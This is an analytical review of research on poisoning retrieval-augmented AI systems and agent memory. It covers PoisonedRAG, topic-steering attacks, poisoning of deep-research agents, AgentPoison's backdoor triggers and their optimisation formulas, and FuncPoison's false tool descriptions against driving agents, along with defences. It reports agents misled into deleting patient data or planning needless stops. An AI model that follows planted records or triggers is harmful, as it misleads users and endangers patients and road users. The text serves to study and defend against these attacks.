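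These results probably exaggerate what an operator can achieve by adding good material. Zhang and colleagues knew which questions the attacker would target, had GPT-4o-mini write supporting passages for those questions, and put the question at the start of each passage. The added passages therefore had the same ranking advantage as the planted ones. A hospital could do this for its hundred most common questions, but not for every question a clinician might ask.

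The benchmark's 62% success rate for PoisonedRAG on the original store is also well below the earlier 97%, although the planted passages again filled 96% of the top five retrieved passages. Zhang and colleagues traced much of the gap to the model that wrote the false passages, GPT-4o-mini, which often failed to produce a convincing one. When GPT-4.1 wrote them instead, the success rate against the same answering model rose to 84%. An attacker can choose which model writes the passages, so 62% is not a safe upper estimate.

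More elaborate retrieval designs gave uneven protection. The following results are for PoisonedRAG on the original Natural Questions store.

| Design | How it retrieves | False answers |
|---|---|---|
| Basic system | Once, using the question | 62% |
| RQ-RAG | Splits the question into smaller ones | 70% |
| IRCoT | Repeats retrieval until the response contains an answer | 60% |
| Adaptive-RAG | Only if a classifier judges that the question needs it | 55% |
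| SuRe | Once, then compares summaries supporting several candidate answers | 48% |
| FLARE | Only if the model's first answer has a low probability | 11% |

FLARE resists the attack largely because it often skips retrieval, but this also makes it miss correct material. In the store with 30 correct passages added per question, it answered 77% of questions correctly under the PoisonedRAG attack, compared with 89% for the basic system. FLARE would offer little protection for facts missing from the model's training data, such as a patient's current medication, because the system has to look those up.

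Filters and other added defences gave mixed results in the benchmark, and the most effective, TrustRAG, often discarded genuine passages too.

### When the attacker does not know the exact question

Both studies gave the attacker the exact wording of the target question, but real users phrase the same question in many ways. Zou and colleagues tested rewording as a defence. GPT-4 rewrote each question five ways, and the attack, prepared only for the original wording, still succeeded for 87% of the reworded questions on Natural Questions, 93% on HotpotQA and 79% on MS-MARCO. A reworded question keeps an embedding close to the original's, so the retriever can still find both legitimate and planted passages.

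Conversation changes the question more. Zhang and colleagues simulated five-turn chats in which the last question referred back to earlier turns, for example with a pronoun. The system rewrote that question as a standalone one before searching. PoisonedRAG's success rate with GPT-4o-mini fell from 62% to 44%, and its passages filled 65% of the top five results instead of 96%. Success fell much further for passages that carried an instruction, from 94% to 17%. These instructions name a particular question, which may be why they work less often once the wording changes.

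So an attacker needs to know roughly what someone will ask, but not the exact words. In some settings this is easy to guess, since many people will ask about the dose of a common drug or the speed limit on a main road.

### Steering a whole topic

An attacker can also try to influence every answer about a subject, rather than the answers to particular questions. Xu and colleagues count 31 attack papers out of 64 that pursue this kind of aggregate effect over unknown future questions or records, but only two defence papers out of 56 that address such attacks. Their count includes attempts to extract as much private material as possible, as well as attempts to steer answers.

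In *Topic-FlipRAG*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to shift a system's stance on controversial subjects. They collected arguments for and against more than 80 propositions from the debate website ProCon and had GPT-4o generate up to 40 questions a user might ask about each. The simulated attacker then chose five documents per topic that already took the desired side and edited them to rank higher for all of these questions. The edits kept most of each document's wording and did not change its stance.

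Unlike planting a false fact, this attack only changes how often the system retrieves one side of a debate. With one common retriever, the share of the top three passages that took the attacker's desired side rose by 26 percentage points for opposing documents and 22 for supporting ones. Every sentence in an edited document may be a fair opinion, so fact-checking each passage would not reveal the problem.

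Another language model scored each answer as 0 (opposed), 1 (neutral) or 2 (in favour). Without an attack, scores differed between repeated runs by an average of about 0.24 points. After the attack, they differed from the original scores by an average of about 0.49 points. The net effect was therefore about 0.25 points, roughly as if one more answer in four had moved by a single step, such as from neutral to in favour. PoisonedRAG, adapted to the same task, produced a net shift of 0.09 to 0.14 points.

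A quarter of a point is a modest shift, and the score does not show its direction. Gong and colleagues had made the task hard by editing the five documents least relevant to each topic. In a separate test, the net shift was 0.44 when they edited the five most relevant documents and 0.37 when they edited the five least relevant. They used small models from 2024, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion, so the size of the effect on current models is unknown.

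The retrieval condition is much easier to meet when the attacker knows the exact question, and it becomes harder as the questions on a topic become more varied. Gong and colleagues grouped MS-MARCO search queries into 29 loose topics of about 22 queries each. For each topic, they chose a poorly ranked document and edited it with full access to the ranking model. The edited documents reached the top 50 in only 18% of cases, and a system would show its language model only the top three or five.

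Gong and colleagues also had 54 students explore two topics using either a clean or a poisoned system, then rate their own views from 0 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly in favour). On whether people should become vegetarian, the clean group averaged 0.45 and the group with the pro-vegetarian system 0.61. On whether humans should colonise space, the clean group averaged 0.76 and the group whose system favoured opponents 0.59. Both differences were in the direction the attacker intended, but each group had only 27 people and the paper reports no ratings from before the session, so part of the gap may have already existed.

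### Conflicts with what the model already knows

A capable model may have learned the right answer to a question in training even when every retrieved passage contradicts that answer. Deciding whether the model should then rely on its training is a hard design problem. If it always did, the knowledge base would be pointless, and the conflict alone doesn't show whether the passages are false or the training data is out of date.

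Zhang and colleagues ran PoisonedRAG against ten models, with success rates from 54% for GPT-4o to 76% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. They describe Claude 3.7 Sonnet as markedly more resistant than the others, but its rate in this test was 56%, slightly higher than GPT-4o's. Its advantage was clearer for passages that contained an explicit instruction, which is easier to recognise as out of place than a plausible statement is to doubt. Those passages succeeded 65% of the time with Claude and 83% to 94% with the other models.

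The test's prompt also told models to answer from the supplied passages as briefly as possible and without explanation, so a model that detected a conflict had no permitted way to report it. In a deployed assistant, a reply that mentions two conflicting dates would be much safer than a single wrong date, but this scoring does not measure that benefit.

Two defences in the benchmark prompt the model to use its own knowledge. InstructRAG tells it to explain how the passages support its answer and to ignore them if they seem unhelpful. AstuteRAG has the model write out its own knowledge and combine this with the retrieved text. Against planted instructions to give a false answer, they reduced the attack success rate from 94% to 41% and 42%. Against PoisonedRAG's plain false statements, they reduced it only from 62% to 57% and 58%.

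#### Results on 2026 models

In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) tested the more recent models Claude Opus 4 and 4.6, GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Their agents looked for security flaws in software with the help of 8,651 stored articles. The task differs from ordinary question answering, but the generation condition is the same, since the agent reads a false technical claim and either relies on it or rejects it. In many of the tests, the researchers gave the false article to the agent directly, so the results did not depend on retrieval.

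Whether the agents accepted a claim depended on what else they could use to check it. They almost always rejected a claim when source code in front of them contradicted it. When only background knowledge could settle a claim, newer models rejected some that older ones had accepted. When the agents had neither source code nor background knowledge to check against, every tested model accepted the claim. This last group included claims about how an outside program behaves while running. The agents could have checked some of these by looking up the program's exact version or running a test, but none tried.

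The same pattern appeared with 11 real software flaws. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected the false claims about three well-documented flaws, but accepted those about seven of the eight flaws disclosed after its training data ended. It used specific knowledge of the software to reject the eighth claim, which an earlier model had accepted.

Park and colleagues call the limit of what an agent can check its verification boundary. The idea fits the evidence, but the researchers assigned claims to categories partly by looking at whether the agents had accepted them, so the near-perfect match between category and outcome is weaker support than it appears. They also had few cases, and for some tests they removed correct articles that would have competed with the false one.

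The tests also included a prompt that told the agent to separate claims it could verify from those it could not. In five cases where agents had always accepted the false claim, acceptance fell to about zero. The agents could consult source code in these cases. If no better evidence exists, such a prompt can make an agent more cautious but cannot supply the right answer.

Newer models thus have an advantage mainly where they know the subject or have something to check a passage against. This matters for driving and healthcare knowledge bases because a model may well recognise a false date for a famous historical event, but it has no independent knowledge of yesterday's roadworks or a particular patient's last blood test.

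### Agents that search repeatedly

Most of the experiments above involve one lookup and one answer. Deep-research agents instead plan a series of web searches, read the results and write a long report. Repeated searching gives them more chances both to encounter a false page and to find evidence that contradicts it.

*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) measured separately how often an agent retrieved planted text and how often its reports mentioned it. The researchers added about 13 words to the search-result snippets of pages that hold users' posts. When they altered a single page for a group of related questions, one agent, Co-STORM, retrieved the page for 60.6% of the questions. It mentioned the planted content in 30.7% of its reports, or about half of the cases in which it retrieved the page. Retrieval often failed because the agent worded its searches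 differently from run to run and the search engine changed its rankings. Whenever Co-STORM retrieved the page, the planted text entered its working knowledge base, because nothing filtered the snippets.

Attacks can succeed much more often when the false page does not first have to be retrieved. The survey *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes SafeSearch, a 300-case test that inserts one unreliable website into otherwise genuine search results. The highest attack success rate among the tested systems was 90.5%. Misinformation that is hard to verify was the most dangerous, which agrees with Park and colleagues' findings. The 90.5% is a worst case for a false page that the agent has already found, so it does not contradict the 30.7% for Co-STORM.

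According to the same survey, the study Breadcrumbing found that modern search agents cross-check what they read, so one false page often loses its influence among the others. Attacks succeeded significantly more often when the attacker could add a result to every search and make these results support one another. An agent that counts agreeing pages can then mistake one attacker's pages for independent confirmation.

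An early false page can also change what the agent looks for next. *FORGE* (2026) points out that earlier poisoning studies assumed that a misleading passage does not affect later questions. A deep-research agent revises its plan as it reads, so a planted document from the first search can lead it to ask about a false premise and retrieve more planted documents on the same subject. For example, a page that falsely reports a drug's withdrawal could send an agent looking for the reasons for the withdrawal instead of checking whether it happened. The report may then repeat the error across several sections, and counting right and wrong answers would not show how far it had spread.

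## Hidden triggers in agent memory: the AgentPoison experiments

An attacker who uses PoisonedRAG has to guess roughly what a user will ask, because each planted passage must resemble a particular question. AgentPoison, an attack by Chen and colleagues, removes that requirement. The attacker chooses a short trigger phrase and plants records that contain it. Queries containing the phrase then tend to retrieve those records, whatever else they are about, while other queries retrieve ordinary ones. The agent works normally in everyday use and routine tests, and misbehaves only when the trigger appears. Security researchers call this hidden behaviour a backdoor.

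The 2024 study tested this attack on all three example agents. Its most prominent success rate, above 80%, matches how often the agents retrieved the planted records. The harmful outcome occurred less often, and some of the harm counted may have had other causes.

### How the trigger controls retrieval

The retriever compares a new query only with the keys (the stored past queries), so the trigger has to be in the key. To make a planted record, the attacker adds the trigger to an ordinary query and attaches the action they want the agent to copy.

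For this to work, the trigger must affect a query's embedding more than the query's subject does. Queries on different subjects must have similar embeddings when they contain the trigger, and those embeddings must be far from those of all ordinary queries. A planted record is then the nearest match for any triggered query, but too distant from an ordinary query to be retrieved.

Chen and colleagues turned these requirements into two quantities that the attacker tries to make as small as possible. In the formulas, t is the trigger, Q is a sample of ordinary queries, and q ⊕ t is a query q with the trigger inserted. E gives the embedding of a text. The stored keys fall into N groups in embedding space, with centres c₁ to c_N. The uniqueness objective is:

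L_uni(t) = −(1 / (N × |Q|)) × Σₙ Σ_q ‖E(q ⊕ t) − cₙ‖

This is the average distance from the triggered queries to the centres of the ordinary groups. The minus sign means that a greater distance gives a lower, and for the attacker better, score. The compactness objective is:

L_cpt(t) = (1 / |Q|) × Σ_q ‖E(q ⊕ t) − Ē(t)‖

Here Ē(t) is the average embedding of the triggered queries, so the formula gives their average distance from that centre. The attacker minimises L_uni + λ × L_cpt, where λ sets the weight of compactness.

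A two-dimensional example shows why both parts matter. Suppose the ordinary keys form two groups centred on (−3, −4) and (3, −4), two test queries start at those centres, and λ is 1. A planted key is a query with the trigger added, so the cosine similarity between the two triggered queries measures how well a planted record made from one would match the other.

| Position of the two queries with the trigger added | L_uni | L_cpt | Sum | Similarity to each other | Highest similarity to an ordinary centre |
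|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−3, −4) and (3, −4), so the trigger has no effect | −3 | 3 | 0 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| (−3, 4) and (3, 4) | −9 | 3 | −6 | 0.28 | −0.28 |
| Both at (0, 4) | −8.54 | 0 | −8.54 | 1.00 | −0.80 |

In the first row, ordinary records match the queries better than a planted one would. In the second, the planted record matches better because the trigger has moved the queries away from the ordinary groups. In the third, the planted record has its largest lead because the triggered queries have also moved closer together.

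Chen and colleagues also required the trigger to make the target action likely once the planted records were in the prompt, and to read fluently enough to pass a filter for improbable text. They gave the attacker a full copy of the agent's embedding model.

The planted records differed by agent. For the question-answering and patient-record agents, the researchers changed the stored solution. For the driving agent, they chose real scenes in which the recorded action was already a stop and added only the trigger phrase, so that the model would associate it with stopping. A reviewer who checked those stops against the original recordings would find them accurate.

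### Targets and results

The study distinguishes between the target action, which appears in the agent's reasoning or plan, and the final outcome.

| Agent | Test queries | Planted records | Target action | Final outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Driver | 250 | 20 in about 23,000 | A sudden stop | A planned path that departs from the correct one by more than a set amount over three seconds |
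| ReAct on StrategyQA | 229 | 4 in about 10,000 | A reasoning step that relies on the trigger | A wrong or unhelpful answer |
| EHRAgent | 100 | 2 in about 700 | A reasoning step that proposes deleting a patient's data | A database command that deletes it |

Chen and colleagues counted retrieval as successful only if every record the agent retrieved was planted. They chose this rule because a single genuine record could protect an agent that screens what it retrieves, as Agent-Driver does. They add that an attack that meets this standard would also defeat defences that vote over the retrieved records.

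The next table gives the results for GPT-3.5 with a contrastive retriever, whose embedding model was trained to score matching pairs of texts above mismatched ones. The second column covers only cases in which retrieval succeeded. Normal accuracy is the share of queries without the trigger that the agent handled correctly.

| Agent | Retrieval success | Target action, given retrieval | End-to-end success | Normal accuracy, poisoned store | Normal accuracy, clean store |
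|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Driver | 80.0% | 68.5% | 56.8% | 91.1% | 91.6% |
| ReAct on StrategyQA | 65.5% | 73.6% | 58.6% | 65.7% | 66.7% |
| EHRAgent | 98.9% | 97.9% | 58.3% | 72.9% | 73.0% |

The researchers repeated the tests with Llama 3 and with a retriever trained jointly with a language model. This made 12 combinations of agent, model and retriever. On average, retrieval succeeded in 81.2% of tests and the whole attack in 62.6%.

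Normal accuracy fell by at most one percentage point in the table above. Across all combinations, the largest fall was four points, for question answering with Llama 3. An operator who tracks only routine performance would therefore have little reason to suspect that the store had been poisoned.

### Problems with the headline figures

In the abstract, Chen and colleagues report an average success rate above 80% "on each agent" with less than 0.1% of the store poisoned. The 80% figure is consistent with retrieval success averaged over all three agents, but for question answering alone, retrieval success averaged about 64%. End-to-end success was below 80% in every combination, ranging from 53.7% to 72.5%.

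Planted records make up less than 0.1% of the driving store (0.09%) and the question-answering store (0.04%), but 0.29% of EHRAgent's enlarged memory (two of 700 records). *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) correctly separates the 81.2% success rate for retrieval from the 62.6% for the whole attack, but repeats the figure of under 0.1% without noting the EHRAgent exception.

The paper also combines results from two separate experiments when it presents AgentPoison as effective with one planted record and a one-token trigger (a token is a word or part of a word). Retrieval succeeded 62.0% of the time with one planted record and a four-token trigger, and 79.0% of the time with 32 planted records and a one-token trigger.

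EHRAgent's near-perfect retrieval depends on another change to the agent. Two planted records can fill the retrieved set only if the agent retrieves no more than two cases, and the version that Shi and colleagues published retrieves four. That version would have retrieved at least two genuine examples alongside the planted records, and the model might have followed the genuine ones instead.

#### Gaps between the three success rates

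For EHRAgent with GPT-3.5, only 58.3% of tests ended in a deletion command. The agent often reasoned towards deletion without issuing the command. If the target action had always led to the final outcome, the end-to-end rate would have been about 97%, the product of the first two rates (98.9% × 97.9%).

With Llama 3 and the same type of retriever, the mismatch went the other way. The agent proposed deletion in 21.5% of the tests where retrieval succeeded, yet 65.6% of all tests ended in a deletion command. These figures are hard to reconcile if the proposal is supposed to lead to the command. Sampling error is considerable, at about ten points either way for a rate near 58% in 100 tests, but it cannot explain a gap this large.

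For question answering, the 58.6% end-to-end attack success rate includes any wrong or unhelpful answer. The agent already answered a third of the questions incorrectly without an attack, so the rate is only about 25 points above that error rate.

The older methods that Chen and colleagues used for comparison help show how much of the end-to-end success rate depends on retrieval. Triggers from two of them, GCG and BadChain, rarely retrieved the planted records, yet many tests of these triggers still counted as end-to-end successes. These results are all for GPT-3.5.

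| Agent and retriever | Weaker trigger: retrieval | Weaker trigger: end-to-end | AgentPoison: retrieval | AgentPoison: end-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Driver, contrastive (GCG) | 18.5% | 37.8% | 80.0% | 56.8% |
| ReAct, jointly trained (BadChain) | 2.8% | 44.4% | 64.7% | 70.7% |
| EHRAgent, contrastive (GCG) | 9.4% | 45.8% | 98.9% | 58.3% |

In the ReAct row, the agent answered 40.4% of questions incorrectly without an attack, so ordinary mistakes could account for nearly all of BadChain's 44.4%. The other two rows may have different explanations. GCG chooses words that push the model directly towards the target action, so its trigger might work without the planted records. Some tests may also have retrieved both planted and genuine records, which the strict rule counts as a retrieval failure even if the planted records misled the agent.

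The paper doesn't report a control with the trigger in the query and a clean store, which would separate these causes. AgentPoison outperformed the weaker triggers by 12.5 to 26.3 points in these three cases. That margin is a more cautious estimate of the effect of reliable retrieval than the full end-to-end rate.

### What the attack depends on

Chen and colleagues removed the objectives one at a time to find out which mattered, using GPT-3.5 and the contrastive retriever. Without uniqueness, retrieval success fell from 80.0% to 57.4% for driving, from 65.5% to 25.5% for question answering and from 98.9% to 65.6% for patient records. Without compactness, it fell to 63.0%, 38.6% and 82.0%, respectively. Normal accuracy also dropped more without uniqueness, as one would expect if ordinary queries had begun to retrieve planted records.

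The evidence for the other two conditions is weaker. The condition on the target action should have made the harmful outcome more likely, but removing it raised end-to-end attack success on EHRAgent from 58.3% to 83.6%. Removing the fluency condition instead raised it to 70.5%, so the full method was not the most damaging version against this agent.

#### Rewording and filtering

Removing the trigger from a query should keep it from retrieving the planted records. Chen and colleagues tested this by using a language model to rephrase each query before retrieval. On EHRAgent, the attack's retrieval success fell to 34.0% and its end-to-end success to 17.0%, while normal accuracy stayed at 75.1%. That agent's trigger was only two tokens long, so rephrasing may often have removed it altogether.

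Rephrasing had much less effect on the attack against the other agents. End-to-end success was 50.0% for driving, and for question answering it rose slightly, from 58.6% to 62.0%. Chen and colleagues call the attack resilient to rephrasing in the main text, where they show only these two agents, and give the EHRAgent result in an appendix. Retrieval success for question answering also rose after rephrasing, from 65.5% to 94.4%, which suggests that the two runs differed in some way besides the rephrasing.

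Perplexity filtering, which screens out improbable text and failed against PoisonedRAG, gave conflicting results against AgentPoison in two studies. When Chen and colleagues filtered incoming queries, AgentPoison still succeeded in 47.2% of driving tests and 61.2% of question-answering tests. In *MemPoison*, Wang and colleagues instead filtered records before storage. Their two strictest settings stopped AgentPoison completely, while the loosest let it succeed 39% of the time. The strict settings also discarded useful records, and normal accuracy was 75% and 79%, compared with 89% at the loosest setting. Where the filter was applied may explain part of the difference, since a trigger that reads smoothly in a query can still look odd in a stored record.

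#### Other embedding models

Because an attacker may not know which embedding model an agent uses, Chen and colleagues prepared triggers on one model and tested them on others, including five public models and OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, which is available only through a paid API. The triggers generally still worked, and they worked best between models with similar training. The researchers suggest that models trained on similar text place the same unusual phrases far from ordinary language.

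*MemPoison* offers a further explanation of why triggers transfer better to some embedding models than to others. Its triggers, like AgentPoison's, form a tight cluster away from normal records. Wang and colleagues measured the similarity of 5,000 random text pairs under several embedding models. Some models, including ANCE and E5, gave high scores even to unrelated texts, which means their embeddings crowd into a narrow part of the space. Triggers prepared on other models tended to transfer better to these than to MiniLM, which spreads texts out more evenly.

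This is a correlation across a handful of models, but it gives an operator a reason to test a model for crowding before choosing it. Wang and colleagues also expect triggers to transfer less well to retrievers that combine embeddings with word matching, though they did not test any.

### Getting the records in and the trigger typed

The experiments measured success rates with the planted records already in the store and the trigger in every test query. The chance of harm in practice is lower, because an attacker must both plant the records and get the trigger into a query.

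Chen and colleagues describe two ways an attacker could gain write access to an agent's memory. An outside company may host the memory, or the agent may draw on an unverified source such as Wikipedia. They also point out that the attack needs few records and, because triggers transfer between embedding models, no inside knowledge of the model the agent uses.

Poisoning through Wikipedia is most plausible for the question-answering agent, but even there the planted records were worked examples containing an odd phrase, which volunteers would probably remove from an article. It does not apply to a store of recorded driving scenes or a hospital agent's own past cases, where the attacker would need an insider, a compromised host or a weakness in the process that adds records.

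Later researchers have made the same objection. *MemPoison* describes direct write access as impractical when outsiders can only talk to an agent. *When Agents Remember Too Much* criticises AgentPoison and related attacks for "impractical adversarial models", because the attacker needs access to the store or the agent itself, and so to a user's credentials. The objection is more about how the attacker gets records into memory than about what the records do once there. Later attacks avoid it by inserting records through ordinary queries or files.

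The trigger presents a separate difficulty. An ordinary user has no reason to type a phrase that the attacker chose for its position in embedding space. Wang and colleagues describe three ways around this:

- The attacker hides the trigger in a web page, email or shared document, and the user asks the agent to process it.
- The attacker adapts the trigger to the victim's habits, so that the victim is likely to use it.
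- The attacker enters the query personally.

An attacker could plausibly hide a trigger in the email an assistant reads. But a clinician's question to EHRAgent is usually short and typed by hand, so the trigger would have to come from something the clinician pastes in. An attacker who can query EHRAgent directly could ask it to delete the data, so the trigger would mainly help to disguise the request or get past a model that would refuse an explicit one.

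The driving agent is the hardest to trigger because software, not a passenger, writes its query, which is a description of the scene. Mao and colleagues' published version uses a numerical key with no obvious place for a trigger phrase, but Chen and colleagues replaced that key with text embeddings. An attacker would still need to influence the software that writes the description, and someone with that much control might not need a poisoned memory.

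These conditions make AgentPoison less likely to succeed against a random user, but they let the attacker control the timing. A triggered record can stay unused for months, whereas a planted record that answers a common question may mislead the first person who asks it and be found soon afterwards.

### Later tests

#### Memories that rewrite what they store

Wang and colleagues tested AgentPoison on a plain memory store and on three memory systems that rewrite what they save. They used personal, medical and financial assistants, each with 2,000 genuine records. They planted a single record through conversation and ran 100 test queries per assistant.

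| Memory system | Personal | Medical | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain store that saves text unchanged | 72% | 51% | 43% |
| A-Mem | 31% | 8% | 6% |
| LangMem | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 2% | 0% | 0% |

The table gives end-to-end success. The memory systems dropped or reworded the trigger, and sometimes saved it and the harmful content as separate records, so a query could retrieve one without the other. Paraphrasing both the records and the queries also reduced AgentPoison's success to zero.

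This comparison is not entirely neutral, because Wang and colleagues were presenting a rival attack and AgentPoison was not designed for delivery through conversation. Their attack, which keeps the trigger and the harmful content together in one statement, succeeded in 77% to 95% of tests in the three systems that rewrite.

#### Models from 2025 and 2026

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) re-ran AgentPoison on several newer models in *BackdoorAgent*. Their agents wrote database code, answered questions and planned driving actions. As in 2024, the attacks aimed to cause deletions, wrong answers and unsafe manoeuvres such as sudden stops. The table includes GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, for comparison.

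| Model | Database code | Question answering | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.0% | 48.9% | 92.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.4% | 57.3% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.5% | 37.9% | 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.5% | 28.5% | 39.0% |

None of the newer models resisted the attack on all three tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did comparatively well on question answering and driving, but produced the destructive database operation in most tests. On a fourth task, shopping on simulated websites, the attack never succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 but succeeded in 86.7% of tests with Gemini 3 Flash.

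These rates are not directly comparable with the 2024 results. Without an attack, the driving agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed only 51.5% of its tasks, while Chen and colleagues reported 91.6% normal accuracy for GPT-3.5. Feng and colleagues also do not report retrieval separately, and their test software can alter what the memory returns, so their figures are better evidence of how models respond to planted records than of how often a retriever would select them.

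In a September 2026 comparison, *From Attack Success to Attack Severity*, Zou, Liang and colleagues found much lower success rates on some tasks. They wrote AgentPoison's records through the agents' normal memory channels and counted an attack as successful when a task that worked with clean memory failed with poisoned memory. On AgentDojo, a set of office-style tasks with software tools, the attack succeeded in 2.5% of cases with GPT-4o and 11.8% with Gemini 3.5 Flash, a model from May 2026. On airline and retail customer-service tasks, the rate with GPT-4o was 60.0%.

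The 60.0% may partly reflect how easily those customer-service tasks fail, since all seven attacks in the comparison scored between 46.7% and 70.0% on them. The researchers also asked people whether an agent should keep each entry in memory, without telling them where it came from. With GPT-4o, the reviewers would have kept 9.2% of AgentPoison's entries on AgentDojo and 20.4% on the customer-service tasks, so a trigger that passes an automatic fluency check can still look wrong to a person who reads the whole record.

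#### A model that decides what to store

The effect of a newer model may depend on its role in the agent. Wang and colleagues tested their own trigger attack on agents with a separate memory system that handled storage, and it succeeded in 88% of tests with Claude Opus 4.6 and 85% with GPT-5.4. In Hermes, an open-source agent whose main model also decides what to save, the rate fell to 12% with Claude Opus 4.6, mostly because the model stored the planted content in only 20% of attempts. With GPT-5.4, the rate fell only to 71%.

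Claude Opus 4.6 was much better at rejecting a suspicious record before it was stored than at ignoring one it had retrieved. In the AgentPoison experiments, Chen and colleagues put the poisoned records in the store themselves, so the agents' models could not reject them before storage.

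## Driving agents: what a bad experience record does to a driving plan

A retrieved record can affect a driving agent's list of hazards, then its general plan and finally the path the car follows. Each step also uses a description of the present scene, so the language model has several chances to detect a record that does not match the scene. But the steps share much of the same input, so they are weaker safeguards than the same number of independent checks would be.

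### From a retrieved scene to a trajectory

Mao and colleagues write Agent-Driver's steps after retrieval as a series of calls to a language model, F:

R = F(O, M)

P = F(O, M, R)

τ = F(O, M, R, P)

O describes the present scene in text, and M is what the agent retrieved from memory. R lists the notable objects and their likely effects, P is the high-level plan, and τ is the trajectory, the car's intended positions over the next three seconds. M appears in every line, so even if the model correctly identifies the road as clear in the first step, the stored stop is still in its input when it generates the plan and the trajectory.

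Suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres per second on an open road and the model copies a record of hard braking. At a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the car stops after two seconds. The table compares this plan with that of a human driver who keeps going.

| Time | Human driver | Braking plan | Distance apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 5 m | 4.4 m | 0.6 m |
| 1.0 s | 10 m | 7.5 m | 2.5 m |
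| 1.5 s | 15 m | 9.4 m | 5.6 m |
| 2.0 s | 20 m | 10 m | 10 m |
| 2.5 s | 25 m | 10 m | 15 m |
| 3.0 s | 30 m | 10 m | 20 m |

Researchers call the distance in the last column the L2 error. It averages 9.0 metres here, although the car hits nothing. The same stop in front of a lorry would have the same L2 error but could be fatal.

An agent could catch a bad record, or a false reading of the scene, at several points before the car moves.

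| Step | Possible error | Information that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | A tool reports an empty lane when a vehicle occupies it | A second sensor or detector |
| Memory | The record omits the reason for the stored action | The original recording of the scene |
| Reasoning | The list of hazards includes one from the old scene | The objects that the detector finds now |
| High-level plan | The plan is a sudden stop with no present cause | A rule that requires a current hazard for hard braking |
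| Trajectory | The path runs through an obstacle | The map of occupied ground |

Of these checks, the published Agent-Driver performs only the last. When it finds an obstacle, it looks for a new trajectory τ that minimises the following cost, where τ̂ is the model's original:

λ₁ × ‖τ − τ̂‖ + λ₂ × F_col(τ)

The first term penalises departures from the original plan, and the second penalises closeness to obstacles. The corrected path therefore stays near the plan that the record helped to shape. The check also relies on the system's map of occupied ground, so both the planner and the check miss any obstacle that isn't on that map.

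Agent-Driver saves the text output of each step, so an engineer could read it after a needless stop and find the record that caused the stop.

Later designs keep more evidence about each experience. *Drive by Hindsight and Foresight* stores an experience only after checking that the final answer was right, the tool calls were valid and the reasoning agreed with the observations. *XMind* (2026) stores each action with its outcome and supporting evidence, which the agent can consult before acting.

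### A tool library as another unverified store

*FuncPoison* (Long and Li, 2025) attacked Agent-Driver at the perception step. The agent chooses its perception tools by reading their descriptions, so a tool library has the same weakness as a knowledge base. Text written by someone else determines what information reaches the model, and a convincing description is no evidence that the tool works correctly. If developers take tools from an outside supplier, anyone who compromises that supplier can add or change entries.

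A false tool can do more damage than a false record because it runs code, which can falsify the description of the present scene. A false record only suggests an action, which the model may reject after looking at the scene.

The attacker in this study can edit the library but has no access to the language model or its main instructions. Long and Li first measured how much a tool's description affects whether the agent calls it. The agent called a tool with an ordinary description 18.3% of the time. Misleading claims in the description raised this to 34.5%, and imitating the format of a tool call raised it to 98%. Long and Li attribute the 98% rate to the model's training, which teaches it to copy familiar formats. Much of the influence of experience records comes from the same tendency to imitate.

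They then measured the effect on driving plans and ran AgentPoison on the same system for comparison.

| Attack on Agent-Driver | Mean L2 error | Planned paths with a collision | Success rate, 3 m threshold | Success rate, 6 m threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.46 m | 0.25% | 15.5% | 2.5% |
| AgentPoison | 8.47 m | 3.56% | 80.6% | 50.6% |
| FuncPoison | 10.52 m | 4.58% | 86.3% | 82.3% |

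An attack counts as successful if the plan departs from the human driver's path by more than the threshold at any moment, or if it contains a collision. With a 3-metre threshold, 15.5% of plans meet this definition even without an attack. AgentPoison adds about 65 percentage points to that baseline and FuncPoison about 71. The 6-metre column is easier to interpret because few plans go that far wrong without an attack.

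AgentPoison's rate falls much more than FuncPoison's when the threshold rises from 3 to 6 metres, possibly because AgentPoison's original target was a sudden stop. A stopped car can be no farther from the driver's path than the distance the driver would have covered. In traffic moving at 1.5 metres per second, that is 4.5 metres in three seconds, so a needless stop would count at the 3-metre threshold but not at the 6-metre one.

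The re-run supports the earlier finding that a poisoned memory can badly disrupt this agent's plans. It does not separate how often the agent retrieved the planted records from how often it imitated them, so it adds little evidence about how often those records caused the error. Long and Li also call memory poisoning demanding because it usually needs many planted entries, but the original AgentPoison experiment needed only 20 against this agent.

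#### Whether later steps correct the error

Long and Li sent the false tool output to the planner by different routes. When the output went straight from perception to planning, the attack succeeded more often at low thresholds, but its success rate dropped sharply once the threshold passed 10 metres. When the output first went through memory, or through both memory and reasoning, the success rate was still around 30% to 40% at thresholds above 20 metres.

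The extra steps did not filter out the most serious errors and may have made them worse. Long and Li suggest that each step reinforces the false information by reinterpreting it, though they did not test this explanation. A step that receives only corrupted information has no correct information to compare it with.

They also tried eight defences, which mostly added warnings, markers or safety instructions to the prompts. The best lowered the success rate at the 3-metre threshold from 86.3% to 78.7%. None compared the tool's output with a second measurement of the road.

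The attack had a similar effect on a second system, AgentThink, which has no separate experience memory in this test. AgentThink's mean error rose from 1.57 to 9.86 metres. Both results require an attacker who can alter the car's software library, and an attacker with that access could probably do harm in simpler ways. The Agent-Driver tests used versions of GPT-3.5, and Long and Li did not repeat them with newer models.

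### What recorded scenes leave out

Nothing in the nuScenes recordings reacts to the planned path. To count collisions, the software places the car at each planned position and checks whether it overlaps another object's recorded position at that moment. If the plan is a sudden stop, the vehicle behind keeps moving as recorded and may pass through the car. The test counts this as a collision, although a real driver might have braked in time. A real stop might also cause a crash further back or more than three seconds later, which the test would not count. The 4.58% is therefore not an estimate of how often a poisoned car would crash.

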